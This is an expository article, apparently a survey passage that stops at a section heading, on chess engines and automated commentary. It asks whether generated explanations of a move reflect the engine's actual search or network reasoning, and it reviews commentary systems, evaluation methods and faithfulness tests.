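# Automated commentary on chess engines and whether it reflects the engine's reasoning

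## How engines choose moves and what a faithful explanation would be

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by evaluating positions, usually with the help of search. The best engines have long been stronger than any human player, but they output only a move, a score, and a likely continuation. Stockfish, the strongest engine, does not label moves as blunders or brilliancies. Websites add those labels based on its scores, as the Stockfish project's FAQ explains. Automated commentary turns an engine's output or internal state into sentences that give reasons for a move. These sentences can read well, and even be true of the position, but still omit or misstate what led the engine to the move. Recognizing when this happens requires knowing roughly how an engine chooses moves.

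### Search and evaluation

A classical engine goes through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on, and scores the positions where it stops. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black's two replies lead to positions worth +2 and −1 for White; after B, they lead to +0.5 and +0.3. Black would answer A with the reply worth −1, so White should play B, after which Black's best reply leads to +0.3. Programmers call this procedure minimax. A single move by one player is a ply, the number of plies searched is the depth, and the sequence of best moves found for both sides is the principal variation. A forced checkmate in five moves takes nine plies, five by the attacker and four by the defender, so a complete search finds it at depth nine.

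The FAQ estimates that a complete search examining millions of positions a second would stall at a depth of eight, maybe ten, because the opening position offers 20 legal moves and most middlegame positions offer more. Stockfish reaches greater depths by leaving out most of the tree. It cuts off branches that look poor (pruning), searches doubtful ones less deeply (reductions) and follows important moves such as checks beyond the nominal depth (extensions). At depth 50, version 15.1 examined on average about one and a half moves per ply. Because it skips moves, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth. Speed also helps it search deeper. On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, can search over 500 million positions a second.

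The numbers at the ends of the branches come from an evaluation function. In older versions, programmers wrote it by hand using named terms such as king safety and threats, and a reader could look up which term had made the difference. The current function is a small neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units whose numerical settings are adjusted in training until the output fits a large set of examples. It runs in less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. Stockfish 19, which appeared in September 2026, uses a single such network, which its developers trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong network of the rival engine Leela. One can still trace a choice by Stockfish through the search to a particular final position, but explaining why that position scored +0.4 requires interpreting a network whose units have no names.

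### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It examines far fewer positions than engines such as Stockfish but spends much more computation on each. Its large network has two main outputs: a probability for each legal move, and a prediction of whether the game will end in a win, a draw or a loss. The literature often treats these as two networks, the policy network and the value network.

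These outputs guide a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out in detail. The search grows a tree by one position at a time. From the current position it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result found so far below the move, P the probability from the policy network, n the number of visits to the move, N the number of visits to all moves in that position, and c a slowly growing constant. When the search arrives at a new position it runs the network once, stores the move probabilities for later use, and averages the predicted result into the Q of every move along the path. Take c = 2 and N = 100. A move with a probability of 0.50 and 60 visits receives a bonus of about 0.16, while a move with a probability of 0.05 and a single visit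 receives 0.50. The neglected move therefore gets another look unless its Q is clearly worse.

When time runs out, Leela plays the move with the most visits. This is usually the move with the best average result, but not always, because the policy network's initial preference also influences which moves the search visits. So the explanation that Leela chose a move "because it scored best" can be slightly wrong.

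Leela learns from games against itself through reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a reward or penalty based on the outcome, and adjusts so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The policy network learns to reproduce how the search distributed its visits among moves, and the value network learns to predict the result of the game.

The network still plays well without search if the move with the highest probability is always chosen. Sandmann and colleagues ran a Leela network of about 95 million parameters this way on the chess site Lichess, where it played only against other programs and reached Elo ratings from 2099 to 2306, depending on the time limit. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts the score of a match (a 200-point lead corresponds to roughly three points out of four), but ratings are comparable only within one pool of opponents and under similar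 conditions. Lin and colleagues report in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) that a larger Leela network won 5–0 without search against a human rated above 2100.

The strength of such networks is open to dispute. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on move values from Stockfish, and it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess without any explicit search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) that the same network rated 2299 in a tournament among engines. They prefer "master" to "grandmaster", which they think goes beyond the evidence because nobody has tested these networks at the slow time limits of serious tournament play.

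The policy network can play at master strength on its own, without a search tree or a list of scored replies. A comment that "the engine calculated the following line" then has no search to refer to. Any weighing of future moves would have to happen inside the network, and in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues found signs that some does.

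### Scores, chances and notation

Engines express their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 originally meant an advantage worth about one pawn. Stockfish now scales its scores so that +100 means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong engine and zero means an almost certain draw.

Human games are less orderly, and Lichess uses a conversion of its own, based on games between players rated around 2300:

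win probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · cp))

Here cp is the score in centipawns from the player's point of view. For a score of +100, the exponent is −0.368, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.368)) is about 1/1.692, or 59%. An equal position gives 50%, but many equal positions end in draws, so the figure is closer to an expected score, with a draw counted as half a win, than to a probability of winning.

Lichess introduced the conversion because centipawns mislead people. Losing 300 centipawns lowers a player's winning chances from 50% to about 25% in an equal position, but only from 97.5% to 93% when the player is at +1000. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) uses the same formula to grade the final positions that players reach with the help of a written description.

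Programs and language models usually receive chess positions in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a single line of text. FEN lists the pieces rank by rank, with capital letters for White, lowercase letters for Black and digits for runs of empty squares. It then gives the side to move and details such as castling rights. The starting position begins "rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w".

### One move, three accounts

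An explanation of a move can be about the position, the search or the network. A puzzle from Sandmann and colleagues' case studies shows how much these explanations differ. White has a rook on d4 and a knight on f4, which blocks the rook's path to h4. Black's king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7, and White's queen on b3 guards g8. White plays the knight to g6 with check, the h-pawn captures it, and the rook moves to h4 with checkmate.

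A chess teacher would explain that the knight clears the rank for the rook and lures away the pawn that shielded the king. This explanation is true no matter who or what chose the move, even if a beginner played the knight to g6 by accident.

A minimax search finds at a depth of three plies that the knight check leads to checkmate against any defence, and scores it higher than every alternative. The search does not use the concepts of luring or shielding. An accurate report would consist of lines and scores, mostly for moves the search rejected. For Leela, the report would describe how visits accumulated on the knight check, partly because the policy network favoured it from the start and partly because the search counts checkmate as an exact win instead of using a network estimate.

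Without search, the policy network gives the knight check a probability of 70.7%. Sandmann and colleagues calculated what the network would have played if its later layers had contributed nothing. Counting the 15 layers from zero, the favourite at layer 4 was a rook move to c4, which attacks the black queen, with 69%; the knight check had 0.1%. The rook move stayed on top through layer 8, and the check overtook it at layer 9 with only 15%. The check climbed to 53% at layer 12, fell back to 33% while a quiet pawn move gained ground, and recovered in the last layer. These figures show when the network's preference shifted but not what caused each shift, which an explanation in terms of the network would have to include.

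The comment "White gives up the knight to open the rank for the rook" correctly describes the position, but it gives the network's reason only if opening the rank affected the choice. If the network gave the check the same high probability on a board where the rook could not reach h4, the comment would misreport why the network played the move in the original position.

### What "faithful" means

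Commentary is plausible if it convinces a reader and correct if its statements about the position are true. It is useful if it helps a reader play or understand chess better, and faithful if it reports what caused the system to choose the move. None of these properties guarantees another. A complete log of Stockfish's search would be faithful down to the evaluation of the final positions, but no human could use it. A faithful explanation can also be incorrect about chess. If an engine picks a bad move because its evaluation overrates an attack, a faithful explanation has to cite the attack, even though the attack does not work.

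Researchers have given these qualities uneven attention. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a mapping study that appeared in September, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) sorted 84 groups of related chess publications from 2023 to 2026 by what they examined and how. Of these, 63 examined how moves are chosen and nine examined explanation. Six assessed whether explanations were correct or useful, and five assessed whether they were faithful to the reasoning behind the decision. A study could count under several headings, and no second coder independently classified the whole collection, so small differences between the counts mean little, but the gap between 63 and five is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

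Ciancarini and Pareschi ask separately whether a system can produce an explanation, whether the explanation is correct or useful, and whether it reflects the reasoning that led to the decision. They also distinguish linguistic explanation from grounded strategic explanation, which ties the words to independently checkable facts about the position or to concrete lines. Grounding improves correctness: a commentary program that checks each claim against Stockfish's analysis will make fewer false claims about the board, but its commentary may still not explain why Stockfish preferred the move. Ciancarini and Pareschi also do not accept good moves as evidence of a particular process. A strong move can come from a long search or from a single pass through a network.

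Commentary on an engine's move often comes from a second system, now usually a language model. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers can adapt it by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example inputs paired with desired outputs, such as positions with comments by strong players, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. If the model receives only the position, the score and the principal variation, it can report all three truthfully, but it can't report why the evaluation network rated the final position highly, because its input doesn't include that information. Any reasons it gives come from its general knowledge of chess.

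In self-explanation, the model that chose the move also writes the explanation. This looks more promising, but training on human comments favours text that resembles human reasons, whether or not the model chose its move for such reasons. Reasoning that the model writes before its move can influence the move, because each new word depends on the words already written. An explanation written afterwards cannot have caused the move, though it may still describe the cause correctly. If it only justifies the choice without reporting how the model made it, it is a post-hoc rationalisation, which some researchers have deliberately tried to produce.

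Another difficulty is that studies define "faithful" differently. Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if a player can use it to recover the engine's strategy and select the intended move in the positions that matter. They define a strategy as a mapping from positions to moves, regardless of how the engine produces that mapping. If Stockfish and Leela chose the same moves throughout a puzzle, one description would be equally faithful to both, even though the two engines reach their decisions in different ways.

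Other work on language models calls reasoning faithful when it agrees with the answer, which in chess means that the text supports the move the model then plays. If the text supports a different move, it can hardly be the whole cause of the move played. Agreement does not show that the text caused the move, because a model whose internal computation had already fixed the move could still produce a suitable argument for it.

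The causal sense is the most demanding. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, want explanations that reflect the model's computation "rather than some alternative rationalisation". Ciancarini and Pareschi mostly follow this usage, but in one passage they allow an explanation to be faithful either to the process or to the evidence supporting the decision, and a well-documented rationalisation could be faithful to the evidence. A good result under one meaning of "faithful" is therefore weak evidence under another, so one has to check what each study measured.

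### Teaching players and understanding machines

How much the causal sense matters depends on what the explanation is for. Many players want commentary to help them learn. Viswanathan Anand, five times world champion, said in a 2026 interview quoted by Cui and colleagues that people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why". For a learner, a true account of the position may be enough. Someone who understands that the knight opened the rank can use that idea in the next game, whereas knowing the number of visits in Leela's tree does not help.

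Strict faithfulness could get in the way of teaching, because good instruction depends on things the engine never computed. Lichess notes that Stockfish can judge whether a move is sound but not how hard it is for a person to find, and a teacher will want to discuss that difficulty. It would be unfair to fault a coaching program for leaving out the engine's internal reasons if its makers never claimed that it reports them and its chess advice is correct.

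McGrath and colleagues wanted to understand the machine itself, and they studied AlphaZero partly because a system that surpasses people may have found patterns that people do not know. Commentary that translates every move into familiar motifs (named ideas such as forks, pins and passed pawns) would tend to hide such patterns, even if it was correct about each position. McGrath and colleagues mainly used probes, small models that learn to predict a chosen property, such as the existence of a passed pawn, from a network's internal activations. They caution that a probe shows only correlation, because the network may contain the information without using it to choose a move. Testing for an effect requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

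Knowing why an engine chose a move is most clearly necessary when the move is a mistake. If Stockfish misses a short checkmate, an accurate analysis of the position can show what it should have played. But only the record of the search can show whether pruning removed the winning branch, so a programmer who wants to fix the fault has to start with that record.

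## Commentary systems judged by readers and by resemblance to human text

### Reasons taken from the evaluation function

*The QBKG System* (Berliner and Ackley, 1982) describes one of the earliest commentary programs, QBKG, which critically analyses possible backgammon moves in a wide variety of positions. QBKG composed its remarks from the same numbers it used to choose its moves. It grew out of BKG, which beat the world backgammon champion in a match to seven points in July 1979. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, called this the first time a machine had defeated a world champion in a recognised intellectual activity.

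QBKG stores its knowledge in an evaluation function with a hierarchy of terms. A few broad terms determine the overall score, and narrower terms determine each broad one. Every term takes a value on a continuous scale, unlike a discrete rule, which either applies or does not.

A program with such a function can find why one move scores higher than another by subtracting their scores term by term. In an invented example, move A scores 0.30 more than move B, and the difference consists of +0.40 for a stronger blockade, −0.12 for a piece left exposed and +0.02 for progress in the race home. The program can then write that A is better because it blocks the opponent, although it takes some risk. Without the blockade term, A would score 0.10 less than B and the program would play B, so the explanation names a cause of the choice. Because the program writes the explanation from the terms that determined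 the choice, this holds by construction and doesn't need to be tested by asking readers whether they believe it.

The guarantee covers only the evaluation of single positions, so a program that also searches ahead would have to report the search as well. The programmer chose the term "blockade", and the formula behind the word may differ from what backgammon players mean by it. The comment also cannot explain why the blockade term has the weight it does.

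Chess engines closed off this route when networks replaced their hand-written terms, and researchers turned instead to what people write about chess.

### Learning to comment from forum games

Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, collected more than 298,000 move-comment pairs from about 11,000 games that players had annotated on the forum GameKnot. They sorted the comments into six types: descriptions of the move, judgements of its quality, comparisons with other moves, plans, remarks on the state of the game, and general talk about players or tournaments. *AI-Generated Game Commentary* (2025), a survey that catalogues 45 datasets from different games, starts from the coarser division that sports broadcasters make between play-by-play commentary, which reports what happens, and colour commentary, which adds background and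 analysis.

Jhamtani and colleagues trained a model on these pairs. It receives features of the position, such as pieces under attack and scores from a conventional engine, and writes a comment word by word. Typical outputs were as short as "A good move." Readers rated the model's plain move descriptions about as correct and fluent as the forum players' own, but such descriptions give no reason for the move.

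The forum data also determined what later systems could comment on. These systems discuss moves that forum players made, and they use an engine only to grade a move or propose a better one. A comment such as "White defends the knight" can be right or wrong about the position, but it doesn't explain a decision made by an engine. Only the verdicts and suggested alternatives come from an engine, so we can ask whether the text gives the engine's reasons only for those.

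Zang, Yu and Wan (2019), in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, brought the engine closer to the words. Their network converts the board into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, and computes move probabilities and a winning chance from it. They trained this engine on 36 million moves from internet games, leaving out any game with a player rated below 2000, and on games against itself. They then attached text generators for five kinds of comment, all except general talk, and gave each the information that a human commentator would want:

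- For a description, the generator receives the current board and the move.
- For a judgement of quality, it receives the boards before and after the move and the change in winning chance.
- For a comparison, it receives the move played and the engine's best move.
- For a plan, it receives the moves that follow when the engine plays on against itself.
- For the state of the game, it receives the move played together with that continuation.

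In the last stage, training adjusts the engine and the generators jointly, so the same internal representation is used for choosing moves and writing commentary. The commentary may still not reflect how the engine chooses moves, because training rewards the generators only for reproducing what a forum player wrote about a forum player's move. They can use any part of the representation that helps predict those words, including parts that have no influence on which move the engine prefers.

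Zang and colleagues scored the generated comments partly with BLEU-4, a measure from machine translation that counts the sequences of up to four words a generated text shares with a human reference. For judgements of move quality, their best version scored 20.06%, compared with 16.90% for the earlier model of Jhamtani and colleagues and 13.71% for sentences from fixed templates. Overlap is easy to achieve in these judgements because forum players tend to use a few stock phrases. No system exceeded 1.42% for descriptions or 1.07% for plans, which means that those comments shared hardly any longer phrases with the human ones. A sound comment can also score this low, since two people seldom explain a plan in the same words.

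Human raters ranked the systems differently from BLEU-4, which gave the templates the lowest score of all for comments on plans, 0.05%. Ten crowdworkers who played chess well rated 150 sets of comments on a five-point scale, with two workers to each set. They rated the templates highest for accuracy, at 4.03, ahead of the best neural version (3.91) and even the forum players (3.88), because the templates make few claims that could be wrong. For insight, the forum players scored highest at 3.58, followed by the neural version at 3.51 and the templates at 3.02.

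The system's comments were also rated higher when it used a stronger engine. The stronger engine won 44 games, drew 55 and lost one in a match against the weaker engine, and its comments received an overall rating of 3.49, against 3.30 for the weaker engine's. Zang and colleagues conclude that better playing skill leads to better commentary. The result supports this conclusion for correctness and insight, since a better engine predicts better continuations. It does not show whether the comments report the engine's reasons for its predictions.

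### Tags from an engine

In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022), Lee, Wu and colleagues again separated the engine from the language model that writes the comments. They connected the two through control tags, which are short labels in the language model's input. They gathered 373,919 comments from the same forum and used small extraction models to identify each comment's type, its verdict on the move and any line it recommended. In all but the simplest cases, they had fine-tuned these extraction models on between 610 and 1,800 hand-labelled comments. Other tags recorded the comment's length and any pronouns or names in it. They then trained the language model, BART, to generate the original comment from the position, the move and the tags.

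Once the system is trained, Leela supplies the chess tags for each new move, and it is far stronger than the amateurs whose comments the model learned from. The system subtracts the win probability after the move played from the win probability after Leela's best move, and converts the difference into one of five grades from "excellent" to "blunder". Leela's best move becomes the recommended alternative. The user chooses the type of comment. Lee and colleagues always request medium length, because short comments tend to be dull and long ones contain more errors, and they leave out the pronoun tag to avoid sentences like "I hit his queen".

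To compare systems, Lee and colleagues showed crowdworkers three positions from a game with two sets of comments and asked which set was better overall. Only workers who could find a checkmating move took part. Each test covered 100 sequences, and three workers voted on each sequence. The full system won 72% to 75% of the time against the model of Jhamtani and colleagues. Against a version given the position but no tags, it won 59% of the time for description comments, 55% for quality comments and 54% for comparison comments.

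Lee and colleagues interpret these figures as a strong win over every baseline, but the smaller margins do not support that. In 100 tosses, a fair coin lands heads between 40 and 60 times about 96% of the time, so all three results against the untagged version are consistent with readers having no preference. Their simplest baseline wrote comments without any information about the board or the move, yet for descriptions the full system beat it in only 55% of sequences. For quality and comparisons the figures were 65% and 67%. If readers barely prefer a description of the actual move to one written without that information, their preferences are a poor test even of whether a comment fits the board.

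In one example, the system correctly calls a move good but justifies this with the false claim that White's rooks cannot move. The verdict came from Leela through a tag, but tags don't include reasons, so the language model supplied its own in the style of the forum comments it was trained on. Lee and colleagues attribute many of the system's logical errors to such gaps in the input and suggest richer tags as one remedy.

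They also tested what the language model had picked up about the board by giving it unfinished sentences such as "White's bishop on" and checking which of the 64 squares it ranked most likely. The full system placed the piece correctly 73% of the time. A version given only a list of the pieces did so 81% of the time, although it could not offer deeper analysis. The full system did best on pieces that had recently moved, presumably because comments usually mention those pieces.

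### Concepts from Leela's network

A language model given only an engine's evaluation and best move has to come up with most of the explanation itself. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) tried to give the model reasons as well. They extracted chess concepts from Leela's network and passed the most relevant ones to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from the same year.

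Kim and colleagues took the concepts from Stockfish 8, an old version whose evaluation function still had named terms such as material, mobility, space, king safety and passed pawns. Counting most terms separately for White and Black gave 21 concepts. Stockfish 8 scored 200,000 positions from Lichess on each concept, and the researchers kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring positions for each.

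They then ran these positions through a Leela network and recorded the activations in layer 40, the last layer before the outputs for moves and results. They used a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between two groups of points, to separate the high-scoring positions from the low-scoring ones. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary. The further a position's activations lie along it, the more strongly the concept is present. This procedure is a form of probing. The classifiers sorted 91% of test positions correctly on average, ranging from 74% for White's queens to almost 100% for rooks and space. The task was fairly easy, however, because it excluded the 90% of positions with scores between the extremes.

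To find the concepts that matter for a move, Kim and colleagues compute each concept's score before and after it:

change in concept c = v(c) · h(after) − v(c) · h(before)

Here v(c) is the concept vector, h is the list of activations for a position, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The concepts with the largest changes get priority. In one example, Black moves the queen to d3, and the top concepts are pawns, Black's passed pawns and the safety of White's king.

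The prompt for GPT-4o contains the position, the move, the engine's evaluation and the selected concepts. It also lists every attack on an opponent's piece, to keep the model from mentioning pieces that do not exist. Worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step are included, and the reasoning is partly meant to stop the model from using a concept that was ranked too high. For the queen move, GPT-4o on its own incorrectly wrote that Black avoids exchanges. With the engine's evaluation, it incorrectly wrote that the queen threatened to capture a rook with check. With the concepts also added, it wrote that the move supports the advance of the passed pawn on c3 and keeps up the pressure.

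Five players with an average Chess.com rating of 1776 judged comments from five sources on 50 moves, 250 comments each. Kim and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1:

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Completeness | Relevance | Fluency | Clarity | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum player | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 15.6 |
| Model of Jhamtani and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 8.9 |
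| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 28.5 |

GPT-4o on its own was more fluent and more complete than the forum players, but it was the least correct of the five sources. Adding the engine's evaluation improved its correctness a little, and adding the concepts improved it much more, to the level of the forum players. The 2018 model scored highest for correctness, but its nine-word comments covered almost nothing.

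The judges also marked the kinds of error they found, and could mark several for one comment. References to illegal moves or missing pieces fell from a rate of 0.46 for plain GPT-4o to 0.28 with the evaluation and 0.20 with the concepts. Mistakes about immediate tactics fell from 0.46 to 0.40 and then 0.26. Misjudgements of long-term advantage did not improve (0.28, 0.26, 0.28), and neither did wrong assessments of the move or position (0.32, 0.30, 0.34). It is odd that about a third of comments contain a wrong assessment when the prompt includes the engine's assessment. One would also expect the concepts to help most with long-term advantage, since space, mobility and passed pawns are long-term matters.

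A side experiment suggests how the concepts help. GPT-4o found the mate in 56% of 1,000 Lichess puzzles with a checkmate in one move, and in 74% when told that a mate in one existed. The hint directed the model's own analysis without revealing the move. A concept in a commentary prompt may work the same way, in which case the explanation would be GPT-4o's reasoning about chess, guided by a hint from Leela.

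Kim and colleagues present language as a medium between the expert model's internal reasoning and the user. Their system comes closer to this than its predecessors because its concept scores come from Leela's activations. However, the ranking measures how a move changes Leela's representation of the board, which is not necessarily why Leela favours the move. A queen exchange will shift the scores for both queens whether its purpose is to reach a won endgame or to stop an attack. The formula omits the policy network's probability for the move, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether altering a concept inside the network changed that probability. Their test moves came from forum games, so in many cases Leela might have played a different move.

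They give two reasons for using Leela's activations, though they admit that Stockfish's own formulas would measure the concepts more accurately. A strong network may hold knowledge that people have no formula for, and when a network has a defect, its concepts can help locate the cause. Neither advantage is very apparent here, because the 21 concepts are borrowed from a hand-written engine. The list even leaves out forks and pins, because labelled examples were lacking.

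### A language model as judge

Four hours of work by each judge is expensive, so Kim and colleagues also built an automatic judge, GCC-Eval. It gives a language model the position, the move, the comment and a definition of one quality, along with steps to follow in grading. For relevance and completeness, which require knowledge of chess, the prompt includes the engine's evaluation as a hint: the score of the move played, the expected reply and the best alternatives. The model answers with a whole number from 1 to 5. GCC-Eval then weights each possible answer by the probability the model gave it:

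score = 1 · p(1) + 2 · p(2) + 3 · p(3) + 4 · p(4) + 5 · p(5)

If the model gives a 3 with probability 0.1, a 4 with 0.6 and a 5 with 0.3, the score is the weighted average, 4.2. This preserves differences that would be lost by rounding to whole numbers.

GCC-Eval's scores correlated with the five human judges' ratings at 0.40 for relevance, 0.56 for completeness, 0.44 for clarity and 0.55 for fluency, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Kim and colleagues call the correlation strong, but "moderate" would be fairer, because even the highest figure, 0.56, accounts for less than a third of the variation in the human ratings. GCC-Eval is still clearly better than BLEU, whose single-word version correlated negatively with all four qualities, down to −0.36 for fluency. Comments that resembled the forum players' writing were, if anything, rated less fluent, as might be expected given the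 forum's poor grammar.

GCC-Eval has no score for correctness. It also appears to favour text by language models. Human judges rated comments by plain GPT-4o slightly less relevant than those by forum players (0.49 against 0.52), but GCC-Eval scored them 0.79 against 0.51. Kim and colleagues propose training commentary systems on GCC-Eval's scores instead of human ratings. A system trained that way would learn to write comments rated highly by a language model that has the engine's evaluation, but the score would not directly penalise a comment for giving a false reason.

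### Ask ChessBase

Commercial chess software now offers the same combination of engine and language model. ChessBase, a German maker of chess databases, had already taken a modest step with version 18. ChessBase's *Engine variant with language* explains that the program puts an engine's line into words by naming the motifs in it. The program writes "perpetual check" if a wild position has the puzzling score 0.00. This is close to the actual reason for the score, because an engine scores a repeating line as a draw under the rules of the game. Version 18 also added AI-written passages to its game analysis, though the help page, *Tactical Analysis with AI Support*, warns that they are not always accurate.

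ChessBase (2026) announced version 27 in November as an environment for training, engine analysis and AI-assisted research. Its assistant, Ask ChessBase, can operate the program's functions and answer questions about a position or a game. According to ChessBase's *When Chess Starts to Sing* (2026), the assistant annotates a game by taking concrete variations from the program's existing tactical analysis and then describing ideas and turning points in prose. The article is mainly about the assistant's ability to write song lyrics about World Championship games.

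ChessBase (2026) claims that the feature offers more than a story with variations. It promises "not just an evaluation number, but the REASON behind it", and says that an engine check supports the verdict. In its demonstration, the company opened the eighth game of the World Championship match between Gukesh and Sindarov and asked for both sides' plans. Within seconds, the assistant returned a verdict, an account of the pawn structure and a plan for each player, including Black's use of the c-file.

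"The reason behind" an evaluation can mean either a good reason to agree with it or the cause that produced it. An engine check can establish that Black's plan on the c-file is sound, which is a good reason to agree with the evaluation, but the check doesn't show what caused the engine to produce it.

### Rationalisation as an aim

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) set out to explain a program's action as if a person had performed it, and they state that such an explanation need not represent how the program decides. They argue by analogy with people, who often lack full access to the causes of their own behaviour and make up a plausible account when asked. Others accept these accounts as some insight into the speaker's mind. A program that explained itself in the same way, they argue, would be easy for laypeople to understand, could win their confidence, and would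 be fast enough to comment while acting. They recommend adding other methods where users need a more accurate explanation.

Ehsan and colleagues tried the idea on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. Twelve people played while thinking aloud and matched their remarks to their moves, producing 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates typical remarks for each situation. They then trained a translation network to produce such a remark from a move and the game states before and after it. On three maps, the network's sentences matched the appropriate rule in 78%, 69% and 80% of test cases, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common rule. These scores measure whether a remark fits what a human player would say in that situation, and do not take into account how the game-playing program reached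 its decision.

In a second experiment, 53 adults watched videos of three robots fetching food through a dangerous field, a disguised version of Frogger. The robots differed only in what they displayed. One gave rationalisations, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one showed the numerical values of its options. Participants ranked the rationalising robot first most often and the numerical robot last. All the differences in ranking were statistically significant.

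The reason participants gave most often was the rationalising robot's ability to explain its actions. One wrote that its remarks allowed people to "get into" its mind, but the remarks came from a network that had learned to imitate human players. People liked the numerical robot least, although its display was the closest to how the program decided if the program chose its moves by comparing the values of its options, as programs trained by reinforcement learning commonly do.

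The main objection to measuring satisfaction is that readers can judge whether a reason sounds right for the situation, but not whether it was the cause. The experiment shows this, since all three robots took the same actions for the same causes, and the differences in satisfaction can only have come from the displays. Ehsan and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and their aim is legitimate for a companion in a game or a chess coach who talks about plans. It fits less well with another purpose they mention, helping an operator understand why a machine failed and report the fault, because a fluent account of what a person might have been thinking could send the operator looking in the wrong place. They proposed to study how inaccurate rationalisations can become before people lose confidence in them, which is a sensible question but somewhat worrying, since people might trust inaccurate ones.

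### What ratings and similarity scores can detect

Similarity to human text is the weakest of these measures, though it can reveal when a system writes gibberish or misses the topic. Perplexity, a related measure, shows how improbable a person's words are under a model, and lower values are better. Lee and colleagues found that perplexity fell when they added tags to the input, but in that test the tags came from the human comment itself, so they were bound to make its words easier to predict.

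Readers can judge whether a comment is fluent, and strong players can often judge whether it is correct. The five judges in Kim and colleagues' study agreed moderately on correctness, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. On relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, kappa was only between 0.18 and 0.24, so averages on those scales combine rather different opinions. Checking whether a comment agrees with the engine's output doesn't require judges, because a program can compare the stated verdict and suggested move with the engine's.

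Human judgement also becomes less reliable as the engine's strength increasingly exceeds the judge's. Lee and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers sometimes rejected comments that correctly conveyed Leela's assessment, apparently because they disagreed with Leela. If no human player would give the engine's real reason, readers may rate a faithful comment below one that cites a familiar motif. A player's results after reading a comment test its usefulness more rigorously than an opinion does, but they too depend on whether the advice works.

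None of these measures depends on why a program chose its move. Suppose two backgammon programs play the same move in the same position, one because of its blockade term and the other because of its race term. If the same comment about the blockade accompanies both moves, it will get the same BLEU score each time. Readers who see only the board, the move and the text will also give it the same rating, although it correctly explains only the first program's choice. To detect the difference, an evaluator has to look inside the programs or change something in them and see which move they play.

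## Tests of whether commentary helps a player or names ideas that generalise

Two studies from 2026 also treat the engine as a black box, but they use results a program can compute instead of readers' opinions. In July, Cui, Ling and Ng measured how well a player does when given a written description of the engine's strategy. In October, Press and Golubev (2026) tested in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* whether the ideas in an explanation still hold in positions the explainer has not seen.

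### From a strategy to a small tree

A comment can be right about one move but not help the reader when the opponent replies unexpectedly. Cui and colleagues therefore describe a strategy, which covers the first move and the player's answers to different replies. A complete strategy is far too large to describe even for a short puzzle, so they prune the tree of moves, keeping only Stockfish's best move on the player's turns and the k strongest replies on the opponent's turns.

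In a three-ply puzzle, the tree contains one first move, k replies and an answer to each reply. It has three moves if k is 1, which is the main line, and eleven if k is 5. A five-ply puzzle with three replies at each turn has 1 + 3 + 3 + 9 + 9 = 25 moves. With six replies, some trees were too long for the input of o3, the 2025 OpenAI reasoning model that Cui and colleagues used.

A language model receives the position and the tree and is prompted to write a short, high-level description that another player could follow. The descriptions are compact. In one three-ply puzzle, going from one reply to five nearly quadrupled the size of the tree but only about doubled the length of the text. Part of this compactness comes from omission, since in longer puzzles the models sometimes left out whole branches.

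A second player, either a language model or a person, then has to use the description. Cui and colleagues call their procedure Tree-Expanded Puzzle Playing. The player makes a first move, Stockfish supplies several strong replies, and the player answers each of them. The test continues from the branch that is worst for the player, with new replies and answers, until the puzzle reaches its set length. Stockfish scores the final position, and the Lichess formula converts that score into a winning probability.

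Suppose the player's answers to three replies lead to winning chances of 95%, 90% and 40%. The test continues from the 40% branch, where the player has misunderstood something, rather than using the 75% average, which would hide the misunderstanding. Adding replies gives more chances to find a misunderstanding, and scores fell for every method as Cui and colleagues added them.

### Moves help more than concept words

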